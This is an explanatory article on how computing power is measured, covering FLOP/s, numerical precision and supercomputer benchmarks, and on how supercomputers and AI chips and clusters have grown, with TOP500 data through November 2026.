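# The growth of computing power in supercomputers and AI systems, and where machines exceed human capability

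## What does computing power measure?

Computing power is the speed at which a machine does arithmetic. Engineers measure it in operations per second, whether for laptops, supercomputers that simulate weather and nuclear weapons, or data centres where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most current AI systems are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good. Both training and use consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition, so people who study the progress of AI watch hardware speed closely.

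The same machine's speed can vary almost a thousandfold, depending on how many digits each number carries and what problem the machine is solving.

### Operations, rates and totals

Computers store most scientific quantities as floating-point numbers, a form of scientific notation in which some digits are multiplied by a power, as in 6.02 × 10^23. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers (Carlsmith, 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*). Speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The prefixes go up in steps of a thousand: a gigaflop/s is 10^9 operations per second, a teraflop/s 10^12, a petaflop/s 10^15, an exaflop/s 10^18 and a zettaflop/s 10^21.

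FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip computes, and FLOP is the total computation a task such as training requires, though many writers use "FLOPS" for both. The total is the rate multiplied by the time. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a network that recognises objects in photographs. It needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and needed about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. A chip that sustains 10^14 FLOP/s could classify 10,000 images every second but would take a little over a day to train the network. A machine that sustains one exaflop/s would finish the same training in ten seconds if the work could be spread across it perfectly.

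### Why one chip has several speeds

A computer stores each floating-point number in a fixed number of bits, which are zeros and ones. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent, and the rest hold the digits. The number of bits is called the number's precision. The usual 64-bit format keeps about sixteen decimal digits, a common 16-bit format keeps about three, and 8-bit formats keep roughly one.

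Chips calculate faster with numbers that have fewer bits. A circuit that multiplies short numbers takes up less space than one for long numbers, so designers can fit more of them on the same chip, and short numbers also take less time to fetch from memory. Halving the number of bits usually doubles peak speed, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends. For example, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists Huawei's Ascend 910B chip at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers.

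Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can accumulate over billions of steps. Neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers much better. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern AI work uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, or even 4-bit numbers for some uses of a trained model. Chip makers have responded by adding tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), mostly at low precision. Speeds at different precisions used to rise together, but low-precision speeds have become far higher since tensor cores arrived. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku, for example, have similar speeds on the 64-bit test that ranks supercomputers, at 5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 8 bits, Eagle's peak is 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, almost seven times Fugaku's 4.3 × 10^18, because Fugaku has no chips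 designed for low precision.

### Peak speed, sustained speed and Linpack

Peak speed is calculated from a machine's design by multiplying the number of processor cores by the clock ticks per second and by the operations each core can do per tick. The Chinese machine LineShine leads the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, and was still in first place in November (TOP500, 2026). It has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion ticks per second. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the ranking, list its theoretical peak as 2.736 exaflop/s, which works out at 128 operations per core per tick.

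No real program keeps every core busy on every clock cycle, so a machine's sustained speed, which is the speed it achieves on an actual task, is lower than its peak. LineShine sustained 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80 percent of its peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

The task was High Performance Linpack (HPL), the benchmark used for the whole ranking. The machine must solve a dense system of N linear equations with N unknowns in 64-bit precision, where "dense" means that nearly every unknown appears in every equation. The program splits the table of coefficients into two triangular tables (LU factorization), then solves for the unknowns one by one. For a large system this takes about (2/3)N³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the running time. LineShine's run had 37,647,359 equations and therefore needed about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so at the measured speed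 it must have taken about four and a half hours.

Linpack is an easy test for a supercomputer. Doubling the number of equations multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the memory traffic by only four, as the developers of HPCG, a rival benchmark, point out. When the system of equations is large enough, the machine uses each number it fetches in many operations, so its arithmetic circuits seldom wait for data.

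### HPCG and HPL-MxP

HPCG stands for High Performance Conjugate Gradients. Its equations are sparse, meaning that each contains only a few of the unknowns. Engineers solve such equations when they simulate heat spreading through a block of metal, where the temperature at one point depends directly only on the points next to it. The machine fetches each coefficient from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. Since a coefficient is a 64-bit number, which occupies eight bytes, each of the two operations requires at least four bytes of memory traffic. Performance on the standard version of the test therefore depends mainly on the memory system. HPCG's developers acknowledge this and present the test as a complement to Linpack, whose pattern of work still resembles that of some important applications but not others.

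HPL-MxP departs from Linpack in the opposite direction. Like Linpack, it solves a dense system of equations, but the machine may do the factorization, which takes most of the operations, at low precision. This gives a slightly inaccurate answer quickly. The program then puts that answer into the original equations, calculates in 64-bit arithmetic how far the two sides differ, uses the low-precision factors to estimate a correction, and repeats until the solution is as accurate as a 64-bit calculation would have made it. The rules of HPL-AI, the benchmark's older name, require that final accuracy. Each round of correction takes on the order of N² operations, compared with N³ for the factorization, so on a large system the corrections add very little work.

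El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that the US government uses for nuclear weapons work, has run all three. Its scores for November 2025 come from TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025).

| Benchmark | Equations | Precision | El Capitan's score | Relative to Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack (HPL) | dense | 64-bit | 1.809 exaflop/s | 1 |
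| HPCG | sparse | 64-bit | 17.41 petaflop/s | about 1/104 |
| HPL-MxP | dense | low, then corrected to 64-bit accuracy | 16.7 exaflop/s | 9.2 |

El Capitan's highest score is about 960 times its lowest, on the same hardware. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2025), Frontier, another American machine, also reaches about 1 percent of its Linpack speed on sparse equations. Fugaku reaches 3.6 percent, so its HPCG score of 16.0 petaflop/s almost equals El Capitan's, although its Linpack score is only a quarter as high.

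The HPL-MxP score is the operation count of ordinary Linpack divided by the running time, as Lockwood explains in the technical note *HPL-MxP*. El Capitan's 16.7 exaflop/s is therefore the speed that a 64-bit machine would have needed to finish as soon, not the rate at which El Capitan performed 64-bit operations. Lockwood thinks the benchmark is poor because its equations are an easy kind that suits low precision, nearly all the time goes into the rough first answer, and halving the precision roughly doubles the score although the problem and the final accuracy stay the same. The organisers set a minimum of 16 bits after entries with 8-bit arithmetic began to appear around November 2025. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025), by the benchmark's designers, describes the aim as making good use of modern accelerators while keeping a link to the established Linpack solver. The bias that Lockwood objects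 to is arguably useful for someone interested in AI, since AI work also consists mostly of low-precision matrix multiplication, but the benchmark is a much weaker guide to scientific work in general.

Rankings also change with the test. LineShine beats El Capitan on Linpack and HPCG, but its score of 7.92 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP is less than half of El Capitan's. TOP500 attributes this to LineShine's lack of special low-precision circuits. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that experts interviewed by Reuters said first place on the TOP500 does not make a machine the fastest for AI.

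An exaflops figure is nearly useless for comparison without a stated precision and benchmark. Pilz and colleagues put the March 2025 performance of Colossus, the AI company xAI's cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips, at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is 110 times El Capitan's Linpack score, but only 12 times its score on HPL-MxP, which also involves low-precision arithmetic. Even the lower ratio compares an advertised maximum for Colossus with a measured result for El Capitan, so it probably overstates Colossus's advantage.

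### Memory and links

Arithmetic speed is only one limit on a computer's performance. Carlsmith notes that a machine's arithmetic units sit idle if it cannot store the information it needs or move it fast enough, and that FLOP/s is often not the bottleneck in AI or in models of the brain.

Memory capacity is the amount of data a machine can store for quick access. LineShine's table of coefficients for Linpack held 1.4 × 10^15 numbers, or about 11 petabytes. In a large brain simulation run by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, the connection strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He could not store that much, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step, according to Carlsmith. The same limit applies to single chips. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and its successor, the H200, differs mainly in having 141,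 according to Epoch AI. A neural network with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each fills 140 gigabytes. It barely fits on one H200, with almost no room for working data, and needs two H100s. At 8 bits it would fit on one H100, which is another reason developers like low precision.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data travel between the memory and the arithmetic circuits. A shortage of it limits El Capitan's speed on the HPCG benchmark to 17.41 petaflop/s. At four bytes per operation, that speed requires about 70 petabytes of traffic every second, and running HPCG at the machine's Linpack speed would require more than 7 exabytes a second. Memory bandwidth also limits a chatbot that serves a single user, because a typical one reads all its parameters from memory for each fragment of a word it produces and uses each of them only once or twice. Operators get around this by handling many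 users' requests together, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all.

When a task is too big for one chip, the links between chips matter. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging partial results, and they calculate nothing while they wait for data. Epoch AI calls networking equipment "vitally important" for clusters, and its figures imply that cables, switches and similar equipment bring in 15 to 20 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Two installations with the same chips have the same peak speed, but can differ considerably in the size of model they can train efficiently.

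### The H100-equivalent

AI companies rarely run Linpack on their clusters, and they buy chips of many makes, so analysts add up their computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In dense operations, the chip processes every number, including zeros. Chipmakers often advertise a figure twice as high for a mode that skips some zeros, but Epoch AI doesn't use it.

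One H100-equivalent is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits. The documentation by You and colleagues lists Google's older TPU v3 at 1.23 × 10^14 operations per second and 0.0622 H100-equivalents, and dividing the first number by the second gives this value. At 16 bits the H100 is half as fast, at about 10^15 FLOP/s, which matches Colossus's 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s from 200,000 chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents therefore has a peak of roughly 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2 × 10^20 at 8 bits.

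The unit has the same weaknesses as any peak figure. Epoch AI itself calls it an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. It also ignores memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 even though it can hold 76 percent more data.

### From doubling times to yearly growth

Writers on computing power usually give its growth as a doubling time, the time in which a quantity that grows at a constant rate doubles. If that time is T months, a year contains 12/T doublings, and the quantity grows each year by a factor of

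2^(12/T).

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, which means it grew by a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, each year. A doubling time of seven months gives an annual factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. The difference compounds, so after five years a quantity that doubles every nine months has grown about 100-fold, and one that doubles every seven months about 380-fold.

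## How fast have the largest supercomputers grown, and why?

The fastest machine on the first TOP500 list, in June 1993, ran the Linpack test at 59.7 gigaflop/s. LineShine, the fastest in 2026, runs it at 2.198 exaflop/s, about 37 million times as fast. On average, the top speed grew about 1.7 times a year over those 33 years, or doubled every 16 months. It nearly doubled every year until 2008, but has doubled only once since 2022.

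### From megaflops to exaflops

In 1964, Control Data Corporation delivered the CDC 6600, which many historians call the first supercomputer. Its designer, Seymour Cray, gave it ten units that could work on different instructions at the same time. His Cray-1 of 1976 added vector processing, in which one instruction applies the same operation to a row of numbers. ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, passed a teraflop/s by linking more than 7,000 Intel processors of a kind also used in office computers. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, passed a petaflop/s by combining ordinary processors with chips related to the one in the PlayStation 3. TOP500's *November 2023* (2023) describes Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, as the first machine to reach an exaflop/s.

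| Machine | Year | Speed | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 6600 | 1964 | about 3 megaflop/s | |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 160 megaflop/s | 1.4 times |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 1.07 teraflop/s | 1.5 times |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 1.03 petaflop/s | 1.9 times |
| Frontier | 2022 | 1.10 exaflop/s | 1.6 times |
| LineShine | 2026 | 2.20 exaflop/s | 1.2 times |

The first two speeds are design peaks and the others are Linpack results, so the growth between the Cray-1 and ASCI Red was slightly greater than the table shows. Going from teraflops to petaflops took eleven years, and going from petaflops to exaflops took fourteen. At the pace since 2022, another factor of a thousand would take about forty years, although four years is a short period to extrapolate from.

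### Why published growth rates differ

The TOP500 list began as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany. Its compilers made a second list later in 1993, found the comparison useful, and have published a new one every June and November since, according to TOP500.

A growth rate calculated from two endpoints depends on which machines are used, but the long-run rate is fairly stable. If the series ends in November 2023, when Frontier led with 1.194 exaflop/s, speed grows by a factor of 1.74 a year. The combined speed of all 500 machines has grown almost as quickly, from a little over 1 teraflop/s in 1993 to 19.57 exaflop/s in November 2026, a factor of about 1.65 a year.

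Pilz and colleagues give a much lower rate, writing that the speed of the largest TOP500 machine grew by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023. They cite *Green HPC* (2024), a study by Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues of the energy use of supercomputers. *Green HPC* reports an average doubling time of 1.87 years for Linpack speed, which is equivalent to that rate. But it doesn't specify whether this figure describes the top machine or the average of all 500, and the graph it refers to shows both.

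The figure of 1.45 times a year probably describes the list as a whole since about 2010. A table in the same paper shows growth over three four-year periods from November 2010 to November 2022. Multiplied together, these give 111-fold growth for the 500 machines combined, or 1.48 times a year, and 430-fold growth for the leader, or 1.66 times a year. The figure doesn't fit the whole list since 1993, and it can't describe the leader over that period either. At 1.45 times a year from 59.7 gigaflop/s, the leader would have reached about 5 petaflop/s by late 2023, and Frontier was roughly 250 times faster than that. Pilz and colleagues used the figure to argue that AI supercomputers, at 2.5 times a year, have grown faster than scientific ones, and that conclusion still holds if the scientific ones grew 1.7 times a year.

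### The slowdown

The top speed jumps when a new machine takes first place, so growth over several years is more informative than growth from one list to the next. The first three rows below are from Benhari and colleagues. The last row applies the same calculation to the lists of November 2022, when the total was 4.86 exaflop/s, and November 2026.

| Four years to November | Fastest machine, Linpack | All 500 machines, Linpack | Fastest machine, HPCG |
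|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 13.2 times | 7.1 times | |
| 2018 | 4.2 times | 4.6 times | |
| 2022 | 7.7 times | 3.4 times | 5.5 times |
| 2026 | 2.0 times | 4.0 times | 1.4 times |

Growth has slowed much more for the largest machine than for the list as a whole. On HPCG, a test that uses sparse equations and depends on memory, the best score has risen only from Fugaku's 16.0 petaflop/s to LineShine's 22.0. Meanwhile, the combined Linpack speed of the 500 machines quadrupled, growing slightly faster than in the previous four years. Frontier was the only exascale machine on the 2022 list. There are now five, which together supply 38 percent of the combined speed. Laboratories have kept building very large machines, but each new leader is only modestly faster than the last.

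Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, date the break in the list's growth to 2013 and find that speeds have doubled about every two years since. They extrapolate to an average of around 130 petaflop/s per machine in 2030. The projection is on course, because the average was 39 petaflop/s in November 2026 and would reach 130 in the spring of 2030 if it doubled every two years.

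*Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, an earlier post on the website of the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, found a sharper slowdown. It reported that the speed of the most powerful machines doubled every year from 2002 to 2009, then every 2.3 years over the next decade. The table above implies that the leader's speed doubled about every 1.4 years between 2010 and 2018. The results probably differ because Koomey's analysis groups machines by the year they started operating and counts each one once, so in a year without a new leader, the fastest newcomer may be far slower than the machine in first place.

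Some of the recent growth comes from machines that were already running. Frontier's speed rose from 1.102 exaflop/s at its debut to 1.194 in 2023 and 1.353 now, and the 13 percent gain since 2023 came with only 4 percent more cores. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) also records a new measurement for El Capitan.

### Where the factor of 37 million came from

The leader in 1993 was the CM-5, which Thinking Machines Corporation built for Los Alamos. Its design differs greatly from LineShine's, but each machine's speed is a product of the same few quantities.

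| | CM-5 (1993) | LineShine (2026) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1,024 | 45,360 | 44 |
| Cores per processor | 1 | 304 | 304 |
| Operations per core per clock tick | 4 | 128 | 32 |
| Clock ticks per second | 32 million | 1.55 billion | 48 |
| Share of peak reached on Linpack | 46% | 80% | 1.8 |

The factors multiply to about 37 million. The split between the rows is rough, because a CM-5 "processor" was really a small group of chips, but most of the growth clearly happened inside the processor, which became about 470,000 times faster. Having more processors contributed a factor of only 44.

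### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. Moore's law usually refers to this later version, which says that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits) doubles about every two years. It is an observed trend that manufacturers adopted as a target, and no physical principle guarantees it.

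If the number of transistors doubles every two years, as Moore's law predicts, it grows by a factor of about 93,000 over 33 years. LineShine's processors perform 9,700 times as many operations per tick as the CM-5's, so that growth could supply the extra arithmetic circuits and still leave most of the new transistors for memory and control. Benhari and colleagues note that writers often extend the law to the speed of whole supercomputers. But more transistors don't automatically make a computer faster, because designers have to find useful work for them to do in parallel and power them without overheating the chip.

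### Dennard scaling and its failure

For about three decades, overheating was a manageable problem. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (a measure of how much charge it must move), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Suppose that engineers shrink every length on the chip to 0.7 of its former size. The capacitance falls to 0.7 of what it was. If they also lower the voltage to 0.7, the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast, and its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Its area has also halved (0.7² is 0.49), so each square millimetre of chip uses the same power as before. This is Dennard scaling. Each generation of chips had twice as many transistors in the same space and ran them 40 percent faster, with no extra heat.

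The scheme depends on lowering the voltage every time, and in the mid-2000s that became impractical. Even a transistor that is switched off leaks a little current. To work at a lower voltage, it must also switch on at a lower voltage, and each tenth of a volt taken off the switch-on voltage increases the leakage roughly tenfold. Below about one volt, leakage cancelled most of the savings.

With the voltage fixed, the same shrink gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1, so a transistor uses about as much power as before. It takes up half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Even if the clock speed stays the same, the heat per square millimetre rises by about 40 percent per generation. Chip makers therefore stopped raising clock speeds. In 2004, Intel sold a desktop processor that ran at 3.8 billion ticks per second. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists El Capitan's processors at 1.8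 billion and Frontier's at 2 billion, and LineShine's are slower than both.

Researchers disagree about when this reached supercomputers and how much of the slowdown it explains. According to Benhari and colleagues, a 2015 study by the compilers of the TOP500 dated the slowdown to 2008 and linked it to slower growth in the number of components. A 2021 paper by Milojicic and colleagues attributed it to the end of Dennard scaling. The two explanations are compatible, because after clock speeds stalled, builders could keep up the old pace for a few years by adding processors, and slowed down when extra processors became too expensive to buy and power.

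### More cores and accelerators

Moore's law continued after Dennard scaling failed, so chip designers still had more transistors each year. They put several cores on each processor and widened each core so that it could do more operations per clock cycle. These changes only help with problems that can be divided into many pieces, and Linpack divides extremely well.

They also turned to accelerators, chips with thousands of simple arithmetic units and relatively little circuitry for controlling which instruction runs next. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), which designers first developed to calculate the colours of many pixels at once. An accelerator uses a larger share of its transistors and electricity for arithmetic than a general-purpose processor (CPU) does. In November 2026, 291 of the 500 machines used accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest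 supercomputer in the world crown*.

The efficiency of the best machine on the Green500, which ranks the same supercomputers by speed per watt, rose from 4.5 gigaflop/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 in 2023. *Green HPC* found that machines with accelerators were about ten times as efficient as those without. But machines with accelerators are harder to program, and the paper suggests this is why the average machine on the list now reaches a smaller share of its peak speed while the leaders still do well.

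Peter Kogge and Timothy Dysart predicted in 2011 that only machines with accelerators would reach an exaflop/s, and that they might need up to 100 megawatts. Frontier used about a fifth of that power. LineShine has since reached two exaflop/s with CPUs alone. Its efficiency, 52 gigaflop/s per watt, is close to Frontier's and twice that of Aurora, an American exascale machine with accelerators. Each of LineShine's cores does four times as many operations per clock cycle as a core in Fugaku, another CPU-only machine, so its CPUs must contain very wide arithmetic circuits. This makes them less distinct from accelerators than the name suggests.

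Efficiency has since improved much more slowly. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists a new fastest machine, but the most efficient one reaches 73.28 gigaflop/s per watt, only 12 percent more than the best of 2023. One likely reason is that chip makers now design accelerators for AI and devote new transistors to low-precision arithmetic, which Linpack does not use. SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia's B200 chips, scores 24.4 times as high on the mixed-precision test HPL-MxP as on Linpack. For JUPITER, which uses Nvidia's previous generation of chips, the ratio is 7.9.

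### Budgets and electricity

Supercomputers have also grown because governments paid for bigger ones. A Cray-1 cost around 8 million dollars in the late 1970s, perhaps 40 million in today's money, while the contract for Frontier was worth more than 600 million. Pilz and colleagues say AI supercomputers, which companies pay for, have grown faster because public budgets for supercomputers rose only slowly and because AI chips improved more quickly than CPUs.

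Power use rose steeply while builders were making up for stalled clock speeds. Roadrunner used about 2.4 megawatts in 2008, and China's Tianhe-2, the fastest machine in 2013, used about 18 megawatts, not counting its cooling. Benhari and colleagues found that the average power use of the leading machines then stayed almost constant until 2018 and doubled by 2022. The break they found in performance growth in 2013 coincides with the end of the steep rise in power use, which suggests that electricity had become the limit.

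Almost all of LineShine's gain in speed over Frontier came from using more electricity. In 2023 Frontier did 1.194 exaflop/s with 22.7 megawatts. LineShine is 1.84 times as fast and uses 1.86 times as much power. Its 42.2 megawatts would supply about 34,000 American households. El Capitan and JUPITER are more efficient, at 61 and 63 gigaflop/s per watt, but they are at most a fifth more efficient than Frontier was in 2023.

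### The list of November 2026

TOP500 published its 68th list on 16 November 2026. The top ten had not changed since June, and the first five were all exascale machines.

| Rank | Machine | Country | Linpack speed | Power | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | China | 2.198 exaflop/s | 42.2 MW | CPUs only |
| 2 | El Capitan | United States | 1.809 exaflop/s | 29.7 MW | AMD combined CPU and GPU |
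| 3 | Frontier | United States | 1.353 exaflop/s | 24.6 MW | AMD CPUs and GPUs |
| 4 | Aurora | United States | 1.012 exaflop/s | 38.7 MW | Intel CPUs and GPUs |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 exaflop/s | 15.8 MW | Nvidia combined CPU and GPU |

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, is the first Chinese machine to lead the TOP500 list since Sunway TaihuLight in 2017. It uses a Chinese processor, the LX2, which Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) identifies as an ARMv9 design. ARM is a family of processor architectures best known for its use in mobile phones.

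Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November list were new, the fewest since the list began. The fastest newcomer, South Korea's Hanggang, ranked twelfth with 342.6 petaflop/s. The combined speed rose 4.4 percent in six months to 19.57 exaflop/s, Tom's Hardware reports. It had risen 25 percent in the previous six months, from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflop/s, and LineShine alone accounted for more than half of that increase. Speeds grew more further down the November list, where the machine in 50th place was 12 percent faster than the one in that position in June.

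TOP500 attributes this to new hardware going to AI data centres. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes TOP500 citing an estimate that five large American cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. TOP500 concludes that growth has moved "from capability systems to capacity systems", meaning from machines that solve a single enormous problem to installations that handle many jobs. ITPro adds that AI companies' purchases have made memory and other parts hard for everyone else to get.

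This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Benhari and colleagues found that turnover fell markedly after 2010, well before the AI boom, and settled at about 100 new machines a year from 2020. The Next Platform (2025) counted 45 new machines in November 2025, which fits that rate. A shortage of parts could explain the further drop to 27, but not the longer decline. TOP500 also describes the November results as a mature phase in the current round of installations, and says the next change at the top awaits a new generation of large machines. If that is right, turnover should recover when those machines arrive. At 27 newcomers every six months, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years.

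### Machines that never appear

Owners submit their results voluntarily, and Benhari and colleagues note that almost nobody checks them independently. Some of the world's largest computers are missing altogether.

China's national laboratories are the best-known case. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that the country had several exascale-class machines but no longer took part in the list. One of them is generally thought to be Sunway OceanLight. Pilz and colleagues found few details about it but include it in their data with more than 100,000 chips. Frontier was therefore the first exascale machine only among those on the list. LineShine's appearance has not reversed China's withdrawal. The country had more than 200 machines on the list in 2019, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 now, against 163 for the United States.

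In the United States, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois also does not submit Linpack scores for the ranking. The Next Platform calls this a boycott and points out that such centres may well still run Linpack when they test a new machine.

The largest gap in the TOP500 is the AI industry's clusters. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is a rare exception. It achieved 561.2 petaflop/s with about 14,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 39 teraflop/s per chip. At the same speed per chip, the 200,000 chips that xAI's Colossus had in March 2025 would score about 7.8 exaflop/s, three and a half times as much as LineShine. A machine of that size would lose some speed to communication between chips, and xAI has never published a Linpack result. Still, the fastest computer in the world, even at the 64-bit arithmetic that the TOP500 measures, is quite likely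 an AI cluster that isn't on the list.

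## How much computing power do AI developers have, and how fast is it growing?

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The record for a single site has more than tripled every year since 2024, while the top speed on the TOP500 has only doubled since 2022. AI chips get about 1.6 times as fast each year, and the computing power of the largest sites grows faster because companies also put more chips in each site. The total computation used in the largest training runs grows faster still, about fivefold a year, because the runs also last longer.

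### Matrix units, short numbers and fast memory

AI chips have gained speed mainly by specialising in matrix multiplication. An ordinary arithmetic core on an Nvidia chip does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. The first tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, could each multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third to the result in a single tick. Each of the 16 numbers in the answer needs four multiplications and four additions, which makes 128 operations in total. A tensor core also uses each number it fetches for multiplication in four products, which reduces the time and energy needed to move data.

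Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit numbers in 2016. Before then, software had to imitate 16-bit arithmetic on circuits for longer numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 16-bit circuits and tensor cores together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Nvidia's 2024 tensor cores also accept 6-bit and 4-bit numbers.

Since 2016, Nvidia has equipped its main data-centre chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to ease the memory bottleneck. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, joined to it by a very wide connection. An H100's memory delivers about 3.35 terabytes per second. The chip can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, so it must perform about 300 operations for every byte it fetches to run at full speed.

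Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted an exponential trend to each specification, once for all the chips and once for only the best chip of each year.

| | Doubling time, all chips | Doubling time, best chip each year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| Memory bandwidth | about 3.3 years | 2.7 years |
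| Price at launch | 5.0 years | 3.4 years |
| Power | 15 years | 8.5 years |

Arithmetic speed has improved much faster than memory, so the number of operations a chip must do per byte keeps rising. But 64-bit speed among Nvidia's best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, which helps explain why scientific supercomputers have gained so little efficiency in recent years.

Published growth rates for AI chips differ because researchers choose different chips and count different operations. A doubling time of 1.43 years means growth of 1.62 times a year, but Pilz and colleagues cite a rate of only 1.38 times a year for AI chips in general at 16 bits. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, such lower estimates give too much weight to chips that few people use and treat tensor cores separately from ordinary cores, which hides the jump in speed between them. They also reject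 "Huang's law", a much faster trend named after Nvidia's chief executive, because it compares 16-bit speed on old chips with 4-bit speed on new ones. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes chips about four times faster, but chip makers can hardly repeat that gain because there are almost no bits left to remove.

### Performance per dollar and per watt

A faster chip may cost more, so buyers care about computing power per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar bought about 49 percent more AI chip performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The measure, *chip performance per dollar*, is the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter divided by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. To compare chips that use different precisions, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's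 operations per second by the number of bits in each number.

Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on H100s and similar chips. It then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. The estimated growth rate therefore depends on the dates and the method. Comparing only the first quarter of 2023 with the last quarter of 2025 gives a 2.5-fold gain, or about 40 percent a year, which is well below the fitted rate but within its interval.

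Over a longer period, chip prices have risen much less than chip speeds. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as fast on the same measure. Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as the H100, partly because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit.

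Performance per watt has improved at a similar pace. The 16-bit speed per watt of Nvidia's best chips rose by 55 percent a year between 2007 and 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. For whole AI supercomputers, including their cooling, Pilz and colleagues found a slower rate of 34 percent a year between 2019 and 2025. Much of the difference comes from the tenfold jump that 16-bit circuits and tensor cores brought before 2019. Without that jump, the long-run rate for chips would be roughly 30 to 40 percent a year.

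### AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025

Pilz and colleagues count a group of AI chips on one campus as an AI supercomputer if it is at least 1 percent as fast as the leading system of its day. They searched company announcements, TOP500 entries and records of AI models, and found about 500 such systems from 2019 to early 2025. They estimated growth rates from the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. The table lists these rates with the leading systems at the start and end of the period, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and xAI's Colossus.

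| | Yearly growth, top ten | Summit, January 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 2.5 times | 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 27,648 | 200,000 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 times | 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 times | about $200 million | about $7 billion |
| Power | 2.0 times | 13 MW | about 300 MW |

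Summit's speed here is its number of Nvidia V100 chips multiplied by the peak speed of each. The paper gives a figure ten times as high in a footnote, but that contradicts its statement that Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit.

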